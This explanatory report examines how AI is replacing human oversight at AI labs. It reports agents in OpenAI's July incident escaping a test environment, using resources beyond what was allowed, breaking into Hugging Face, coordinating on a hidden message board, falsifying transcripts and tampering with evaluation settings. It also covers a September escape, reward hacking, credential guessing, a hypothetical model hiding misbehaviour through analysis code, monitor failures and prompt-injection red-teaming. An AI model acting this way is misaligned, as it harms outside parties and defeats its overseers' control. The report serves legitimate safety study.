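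In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect this kind of training, scanned its past runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models too. A grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5 percent of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Someone reading 100 random episodes would have had about a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one that this grader had scored. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error had probably done little damage, but warned that OpenAI's tests could have missed a small effect, such as a model learning not to mention a rare but dangerous goal.

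An automated scan found what OpenAI's staff had missed, and it can examine every past run. Redwood suggests testing reward systems in a similar way, by changing only the reasoning in a random episode and seeing whether the reward changes. Both methods work well on faults that someone has already thought of, but OpenAI counted mentions of goblins only after someone found them odd.

### Earlier than code review, and harder to notice

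AI probably displaced human judgement here before it displaced human code review. Researchers had a working substitute for human labels of harmfulness by December 2022, more than two years before Anthropic launched Claude Code. In open-source AI projects, people were still reviewing more than two-thirds of merged code in the second quarter of 2026. The comparison holds best for preference labels and for grading behaviour. People could only ever check a sample of the text used in pre-training, and the continued demand for expert contractors shows that they still supply some of the examples and comparisons.

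*Constitutional AI* announced the replacement of human harm labels in its opening pages, but outsiders can't tell how much training data people have read since then. Code repositories record who approved each change, which let Bodkin and colleagues count reviews across thousands of projects. Anthropic's account of its training checks gives a detection rate for its monitor but not the share of examples or episodes that a person examined. If that share fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, no approval rule would change, and contractors might be as busy as before.

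It is also harder to tell who is responsible for training data than for code, where a pull request has an author and usually a named reviewer. Redwood speculated that Anthropic's reasoning error survived through several models because many groups had built training environments in parallel and nobody was directly responsible for making sure all of them kept the reasoning hidden.

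## Watching systems and responding to incidents

Responsibility is usually clearer when a running system breaks, because companies keep someone on call to answer the alarm. Responding to an incident has five steps. Suppose jobs on a training cluster start failing overnight. An alarm goes off or a researcher notices the failures. An engineer diagnoses the cause, perhaps a faulty software update, and contains the damage by stopping new jobs from starting. Someone then repairs the fault. Afterwards, the team learns from the incident by working out how the update got through and changing its procedures.

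People investigating a fault can also find other problems. An engineer reading logs to explain a crash might see that an agent had been opening files it had no reason to open. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents now do a good deal of the diagnosis and repair, and automated monitors raise many of the alarms. In OpenAI's serious incidents of 2026, though, people still decided whether to halt the work.

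### Diagnosis and repair by agents

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found that a single obscure debugging setting was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days, so Claude was eight to twelve times as fast if those are eight-hour days.

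Claude diagnosed the problem and tested the repair, but only after the failures were discovered and an engineer assigned it the work. The task suited an agent because each trial clearly showed whether the job crashed. An engineer doing the same work by hand would have spent days reading the logs of other people's jobs, which is tedious but teaches engineers what ordinary failures look like.

Anthropic chose this example from its most open-ended category of tasks. Claude's success rate on those tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76 percent in May 2026. Roughly a quarter of the sessions were not clear successes.

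In April, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors, failures in the interface programs use to communicate with each other. The errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix. Even reading 800 fixes, at ten minutes each, would take 133 hours, more than three working weeks.

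People would have had to investigate the crash if Claude hadn't, and they might have noticed other problems while doing so. Anthropic presents the 800 fixes, however, as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they replaced little human attention. They may even have made monitoring easier, since an unusual error stands out more when there are fewer routine ones.

Benchmarks for this kind of work also separate diagnosis from repair. In OpenRCA, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2025, a model reads the records of a failed system and names the cause, but doesn't repair anything. ITBench, introduced by IBM researchers the same year, gives agents a live system with a fault and scores diagnosis and repair separately. In the original tests, the best agents solved about 11 percent of OpenRCA's cases and about 14 percent of ITBench's reliability incidents. Those agents used much older models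 than the ones in Anthropic's examples, so the scores are a starting point and weak evidence of what agents can do now. Separating diagnosis from repair is still useful, because restarting a service can remove the symptoms without anyone learning the cause.

### Fewer questions between colleagues

Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for technical help less often. OpenAI reports that new posts per day have fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek support from other teams. As far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team ended its office hours as agents took over troubleshooting, and now spends the time on other improvements to its systems.

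The figures count questions, so they can't show whether researchers have fewer problems or just take them to agents. Either way, researchers get help sooner and support staff get fewer interruptions. But the people who used to answer questions also learned from them what was going wrong elsewhere in the company. An Anthropic employee said work there had run on "a gift economy of small favors", each of which created "a little mutual awareness". The employee said that Claude was faster, but that every request to it was a lost chance for people to work together.

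If researchers on three teams post in the same channel that their jobs can't reach a shared server, the person answering will probably look for a common cause. Three agents might each work around the problem within minutes, and nobody would learn that it had happened three times. A program that searched the agents' logs for repeated problems could find patterns that no support engineer would remember, but someone has to build it and decide what to do about the results.

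A request for help can also reveal that a task is broken. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, some of the company's training tasks in May 2026 depended on files that agents had no permitted way to reach. A person would probably have asked whoever set the task, but the agents looked for ways around the restrictions. Agents did the same in July during a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

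### The warnings before OpenAI's July shutdown

The July incident tested every step of OpenAI's incident response. The company was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Agents escaped that environment, broke into Hugging Face, and later gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored.

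METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so most of the evidence about who noticed the problem comes from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, signs of trouble appeared nearly eight weeks before the shutdown.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
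| 27 June | A security monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents' activity had brought down a shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
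| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and shut down the service that ran its training environments |

People noticed the problem in May, and software detected it in June and both times in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The June alert reached people, who correctly identified where the activity came from and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board. They knew enough to stop the run and had the opportunity to do so, but they let it continue.

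The response on 5 July mostly succeeded as a repair. Within hours, responders had taken the damaged service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. They also closed the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But they had not learned why agents were looking for weaknesses. By the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and later that day they set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

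According to Scientific American, Hugging Face detected the attack itself and said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July.

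The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. The two companies linked the attack to those agents on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Software had detected suspicious activity at both companies, but people connected the two investigations.

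On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the computers that ran the research environment. A delay that long might do little harm in an ordinary outage, but agents that are extending their access can use the time to extend it further.

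### Who stopped the work, and what restarted

In its accounts, OpenAI says that "responders" stopped the tests and that the company decided on the later shutdown and pause, but it doesn't name anyone who gave the orders. Teams across OpenAI reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff had not always known who had that authority.

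OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. By 23 July it had shut down all known work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

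OpenAI's two-week pause, which fell between 20 July and 6 August, applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Some experiments with Astra, then an upcoming model, continued during that period, and most of the computing power they used went to testing the new safety and security measures. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

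OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about Astra itself. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and required it to run only in more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

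In the week after the new rule, computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The halt slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI most, but researchers quickly used most of the freed computing power for other models.

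### Faster alarms and slower people

OpenAI's main remedy is more automated monitoring. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI models, which check the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Before July, similar monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack began.

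According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system on a known incident, after using hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier page would have helped only if the people who received it had made a better decision than the on-call staff did in June.

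A new rule is meant to make that more likely. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If responders had followed it on 19 July, they would have paused the tests at about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the company's secrets. The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because staff knew the activity came from a cybersecurity test and might have treated that as proof that the alarm was false.

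On 20 September, the new arrangements failed in a different way. An agent in training got around its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

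Detection had become very fast, and a person responded almost at once, yet the run continued for far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it, and a responder who expects a run to stop by itself has less reason to check that it has. After the incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. The model involved would not return to training, and OpenAI planned a new training run with better alignment.

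### Learning from more records than people can read

People also struggle to keep up when they investigate after an incident. METR sent two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' work, as well as the 70,000 messages and files. Reading just the messages and files, at ten seconds each, would take one person nearly 200 hours. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

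The records were not entirely trustworthy either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors and graders used. Even so, an investigator who relies on one kind of record could miss something that is visible in another.

Despite these difficulties, the investigation showed how hundreds of agents had come to cooperate and why they kept attacking systems outside their task, which a routine repair would not have revealed. But it took three people with unusual access, and METR had to leave out OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to establish whether the developer's fixes would address the causes. An investigation of that scope could take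 weeks or months, and a company may have trained another model by then.

### Emergencies without routine practice

AI is taking over routine repair faster than it is taking over the decision to halt. At OpenAI, people decided to let the run continue in June, to resume testing on 7 July, and to stop the work on 20 July. In September, people ended the run because the automatic system had failed to stop it.

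People may not handle emergencies well once agents do most routine repairs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when the automation fails, and some staff already describe something similar. The Anthropic employee who felt superfluous when everything worked said of days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

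The July incident is not good evidence that lost practice is already causing failures. People did the 5 July repair themselves and still missed what the agents were doing. Colleagues who had seen the message board in May had some of the knowledge they lacked. The decline in support questions is hard to blame for this, since teams also fail to share information in companies without any AI. But researchers who seldom discuss their technical problems have one fewer way to pass on such a warning.

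Stopping a run also takes less skill than repairing it. A responder needs a working switch, permission to use it, and a rule that favours stopping when in doubt. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. People would no longer decide whether to halt in those cases, but the change could still make the company safer, because an unnecessary stop wastes computing time while a missed one can let agents break into another company. The September failure shows that people need a way to stop the run themselves if the automatic system doesn't work.

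Restarting safely is harder, because someone has to know why the run went wrong and whether the repair fixed the cause. On 7 July, OpenAI's staff let testing resume after fixing the fault they had found, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Staff who leave diagnosis to agents will have to make the same decision with less first-hand knowledge of the system.

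## Red-teaming and safety testing

Safety testers try to make a model fail before it reaches customers. This work involves choosing which dangers to look for, devising and running tests, grading the results and judging what they mean for the release. Anthropic's system cards show how the company divides this work between people and AI.

| Part of the work | What people do | What AI models do |
|---|---|---|
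| Choosing the dangers | Set risk thresholds and name the behaviours to look for | Point out gaps when asked to review an assessment |
| Devising tests | Write most of the scenarios for broad audits | Turn a short description into a full scenario |
| Running tests | Attack models by hand and take part in biology trials | Hold thousands of test conversations and run automated attacks |
| Grading results | Read a selection of transcripts and mark biology work | Score every transcript in the broad audit |
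| Judging what they mean | Write and challenge the findings, then decide | Comment on drafts |

AI has taken over the most human work in running and grading tests of how a model behaves. People still do much of this work in biology, where a wrong answer can look right to anyone but a specialist.

### How an automated audit works

In 2025 Anthropic built AI agents to run alignment audits, which look for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies in a model. It explained in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that human audits take time and are hard to validate. That October it released a free auditing tool called Petri.

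1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language. An invented example would be "See whether the model hides a costly mistake from its manager."
2. An auditor model makes up the company, the manager and the mistake. It writes the manager's messages to the target model, which is the one under test, and fakes the results of any tools the target uses. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try a different approach.
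3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery and other unwanted behaviour.
4. Petri picks out the most worrying transcripts for a person to read.

In its first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, for 1,554 combinations. People wrote the instructions but didn't have to hold any of the conversations.

A second tool, Bloom, released in December 2025, automates more of the test design. The researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it. Bloom then runs the scenarios in parallel, a judge model scores each transcript, and another model analyses the overall results (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic built these tools because tests take a long time to develop and can quickly become useless if they leak into training data or models become too capable for them.

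Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January and made it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. The third version incorporates Bloom and has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and software it would have in real use. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now includes more than 170 seed instructions, and the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute helps develop it. The institute also uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Sharing Petri gives governments and independent researchers a tool they could hardly have built alone, but testers who all use it may miss the same things.

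Anthropic's broad audit follows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in April 2026 the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. By September it had grown to about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The scenarios were still largely handwritten, so people were writing more of them than before, while AI held all the conversations.

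### How far people can trust the judge

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' scores for 40 transcripts with scores that people had given by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that it put the transcripts in exactly the same order as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75. Bloom's scores also reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

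A high rank correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee that a judge will flag the transcripts a person would. Suppose people score five transcripts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for deception, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is 1. But if a person reads only transcripts that the judge scores 6 or higher, nobody will see the three that people would have flagged. This matters less for comparing models, which Anthropic says is the main use of its audit scores.

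Claude models often judge other Claude models, so Anthropic tests for favouritism by telling a judge that Claude wrote a transcript and seeing whether the score improves. *Section 4b*, part of a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but larger for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to be slightly more lenient towards Claude. This bias didn't affect the audit of Mythos 5.1, because the older Mythos 5 was the judge. The test can't reveal faults that the judge would miss whoever wrote the transcript.

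Human readers are supposed to catch such faults. For the September assessment, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the targeted tests alone produced tens of thousands. If they read 500 out of 50,000, they saw 1 percent. A random sample of that size would have only a 39 percent chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts. Anthropic chose transcripts in several ways, and an AI judge can direct readers to rare cases much more efficiently than random sampling, provided it recognises them as unusual.

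Reviewers may be able to read more of the sessions. At fifteen minutes per session, reading the whole broad audit would take a little over 1,000 hours, or about 13 working days for a team of ten. Some sessions contain dozens of conversations and would take far longer, but the task is still small compared with reading a model's training data.

Human readers can find problems in training, as they did with Mythos 5.1. While Anthropic was monitoring the run, manual review revealed that some practice tasks were rewarding destructive actions. In some of these tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password, so it learned to guess one. Staff then built an automated test for this behaviour, in which all of the company's production models tried to guess or obtain credentials every time. An audit of every computer-use environment found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it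 easy, and Anthropic withdrew those from future runs until it could improve them.

Anthropic had tested new environments for such loopholes before using them, but the older models it used for testing weren't capable enough to find some of them. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. People noticed the problem, and automation then showed how far it had spread. Anthropic has since found that weaker models find more of the loopholes when given much more computing power and better instructions.

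### People against automated attackers

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that red-teaming by hand takes skilled people and a lot of planning and time. Programs can try far more attacks. An early comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), used results from an online set of challenges in which people tried to defeat AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that required a new idea. However, only about 5 percent of users automated their attacks, and they were probably more skilled to begin with, so automation itself may account for only part of the gap.

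The September system card allows a more recent comparison, using tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran three of the four tests below, and Anthropic ran the browser test. All the results are for Fable 5.1 without its extra protection against these attacks.

| Who or what produced the attacks | Attempts per scenario | Result |
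|---|---|---|
| Competitors in public red-teaming contests | 15 | 1.0% chance of success |
| Professional red-teamers, in a web browser | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios breached |
| Shade, an automated attacker, in coding tasks | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios breached |
| A newer version of Shade, in coding tasks | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios breached |

These figures make automation look stronger than a fair comparison would. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it later used for the test. The human attackers had written their attacks earlier, against other models, and had no chance to adapt them to Fable 5.1. Shade also had many more attempts. All of Shade's successes came after a safeguard had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the results apply to the product as Anthropic had set it up, not to Fable 5.1 alone.

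Persistence also appears to have limits. The older version of Shade succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts. If each attempt had independently carried that chance of success, 200 failures in a row would have been almost impossible, yet Shade failed all 200 times in nine scenarios. It could repeat and refine an approach that worked, but it never found one in those scenarios.

People still supply many of the ideas for attacks. Shade's developers combine automated search and reinforcement learning with human insights, and Gray Swan keeps running public contests as models and attacks change. In June, Anthropic also ran a live bug bounty for Claude Sonnet 5, paying outsiders to find weaknesses. The human role in red-teaming has therefore shifted towards inventing attacks, while programs do most of the repetition.

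### A model that debugs its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed that staff had also used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it. It also warned that, as schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

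A small change to an analysis program could hide most of a model's misbehaviour. Suppose a test runs 1,000 sessions and the model misbehaves in 50 of them, a rate of 5 percent. The longest sessions keep crashing the analysis program, so someone asks the model to fix it. The model drops the 200 longest sessions, which include 40 of the 50 bad ones. The program now works and reports 10 cases in 800 sessions, or 1.25 percent. The model might make this change to hide its misbehaviour or only to stop the crashes. A hurried engineer who saw only that the program ran again would accept the change either way.

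Anthropic thought the risk with Opus 4.6 was small because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since the model had helped to repair some of the tests Anthropic relied on. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested Opus 4.6, and their results avoid this problem to the extent that they didn't use Claude to maintain their own tests. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic for its openness but said that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight".

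Errors in test software can go unnoticed for some time even without sabotage. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier assessments of the Claude 5 models had let the models think before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic had already published those results in previous system cards. In July, OpenAI's agents tampered with evaluation settings, although nobody had assigned them to maintain the tests.

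The September card describes an even larger role for Claude, though it has no section on this problem. Mythos 5 and a version of it without safety training played the auditor, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Claude had also reviewed that report's risk assessment.

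Mythos 5 called the September draft accurate and "unusually candid", but raised concerns about what Anthropic had chosen to include. The draft described one incident reported by an outside partner, but mentioned two related observations only in aggregate. It also left out some known gaps in the audit, such as limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic broadly agreed. It said it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two observations, and that no feasible number of test sessions could measure such rare behaviours well.

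A human reviewer could hardly have compared the draft with so many internal discussions in the time available, and Mythos 5 did find omissions. Using the older model also meant that Mythos 5.1 wasn't reviewing itself. But although an older model is more independent, it may not recognise what the newer one can do, as happened with the practice environments. A company's newest model is its most capable tester, but it also has the most obvious conflict of interest.

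### What automation covers and what it misses

Automated testing can measure behaviour too rare for people to count. Throughout the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating that earned a reward. It found such cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes on one large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. At 0.06 percent, a person would have to read about 1,700 long episodes to expect to find one case, and many times more to show that the rate had fallen.

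A purely human team would also struggle to repeat thousands of test conversations between releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, only ten weeks after the system card for the previous version. AI can also speed up the repairs that follow a failed test. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, and it found fixes for all ten. For the failure involving deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap in safety scores, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Petri was one of the tests used to confirm the fixes, so AI was both making and checking them.

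The strongest evidence against relying on internal audits comes from Anthropic, which reported in September that outside evaluators had caught several recent incidents its own tests had missed. In one, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, and the model read files outside it once in thousands of trials. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner may have used automated searches too, so the case shows the value of a different test environment more than that of human readers.

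Anthropic lists several gaps in its audit, including long sessions, groups of agents working together, and languages other than English. It also wants more scenarios in which the model can complete a task only by breaking out of its sandbox. Agents at OpenAI had faced similar tasks before the July attack on Hugging Face. An auditor model could test for sandbox escapes thousands of times, but someone first has to think to write the instruction.

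*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers instead of replacing them, partly to protect their expertise. It compares red-teaming to content moderation, where companies also pushed to automate work that depended on human judgement. It notes that red-teamers lack a standard way to measure success. A company that counts only completed test sessions will favour automation regardless of the results.

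Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity to find these signs, and an AI judge scored them. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good audit score overstates how well they will behave in use, and more sessions of the same kind won't correct that error.

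### Why biology still needs people

Human experts have kept a much larger role in testing whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to work through dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Human grading is expensive, and the chemists' disagreement shows that it is also noisy.

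Anthropic pays for it partly because computers can't reliably tell whether a biological design would work. Anthropic plans to drop one automated test of DNA designs because the grading program may pass designs that would fail in a laboratory and reject ones that would succeed. Experts also catch errors that other users carry forward. In the September tests, the model made calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as established quantities. It usually corrected itself when challenged, but only people familiar with the subject could tell what to challenge.

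Some tests also need human participants because they measure how much a model helps people, and an AI playing the part of a participant couldn't show that. In one exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, Anthropic's partner paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to write a plan. Independent experts then graded the plans and couldn't reliably tell which teams included a plant disease specialist. The plant disease specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had failed to mention. Seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the model.

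Anthropic tested whether agents could carry out an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range the company associates with a higher level of risk. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated and might not respond as people would.

Anthropic continued testing biology tasks with human participants for the next model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The human graders were less impressed, and no report on the first task had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. An AI judge with the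 same weakness would probably have overrated these reports.

People also take over when automated tests become inconclusive. By February, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had been using to rule out that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A survey this small is weak evidence for such an important conclusion.

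## Setting research direction and approving releases

After that survey, Anthropic's leaders still had to judge what Opus 4.6 could do and whether to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still make decisions like these, and that people also choose what to research and which results to trust. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and Anthropic still rates its staff's judgement above Claude's.

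People at OpenAI and Anthropic now have more to decide. In August, OpenAI's experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. Anthropic's staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. How long people keep making these decisions depends partly on how well AI can make them and partly on how much of the evidence people can still take in.

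### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with its researchers' judgement using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

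Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51 percent of the 129 moments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent, or about 17 more moments.

These figures can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic selected moments where the researchers had made mistakes. Suppose a researcher chooses well at 90 moments out of 100 and a model at 70, and the model is equally likely to choose well whether or not the researcher does. The model would then choose well at about seven of the ten moments where the researcher chose badly, so a test confined to those ten would give it a 70 percent win rate even though it makes worse decisions overall.

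Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like and uses it to track models over time. As a check on the judge, it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If *p* is the share of a researcher's decisions that resemble the detours, and the rest resemble the strong moves, Claude would win half of all decisions when

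0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.5

which gives *p* ≈ 0.68. Claude would come out ahead only with researchers who went astray about two-thirds of the time. The calculation is rough, since many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and the 20 percent figure seems to cover several models.

The 13-point rise in five months is more informative than either percentage because both models faced the same moments. Claude may already be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is about to go wrong. But researchers don't know in advance when that is, and one who always took Claude's advice would also abandon many good ideas.

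### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when someone else has defined success. In April, Anthropic published research in which Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

The project had a natural scale. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes:

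share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

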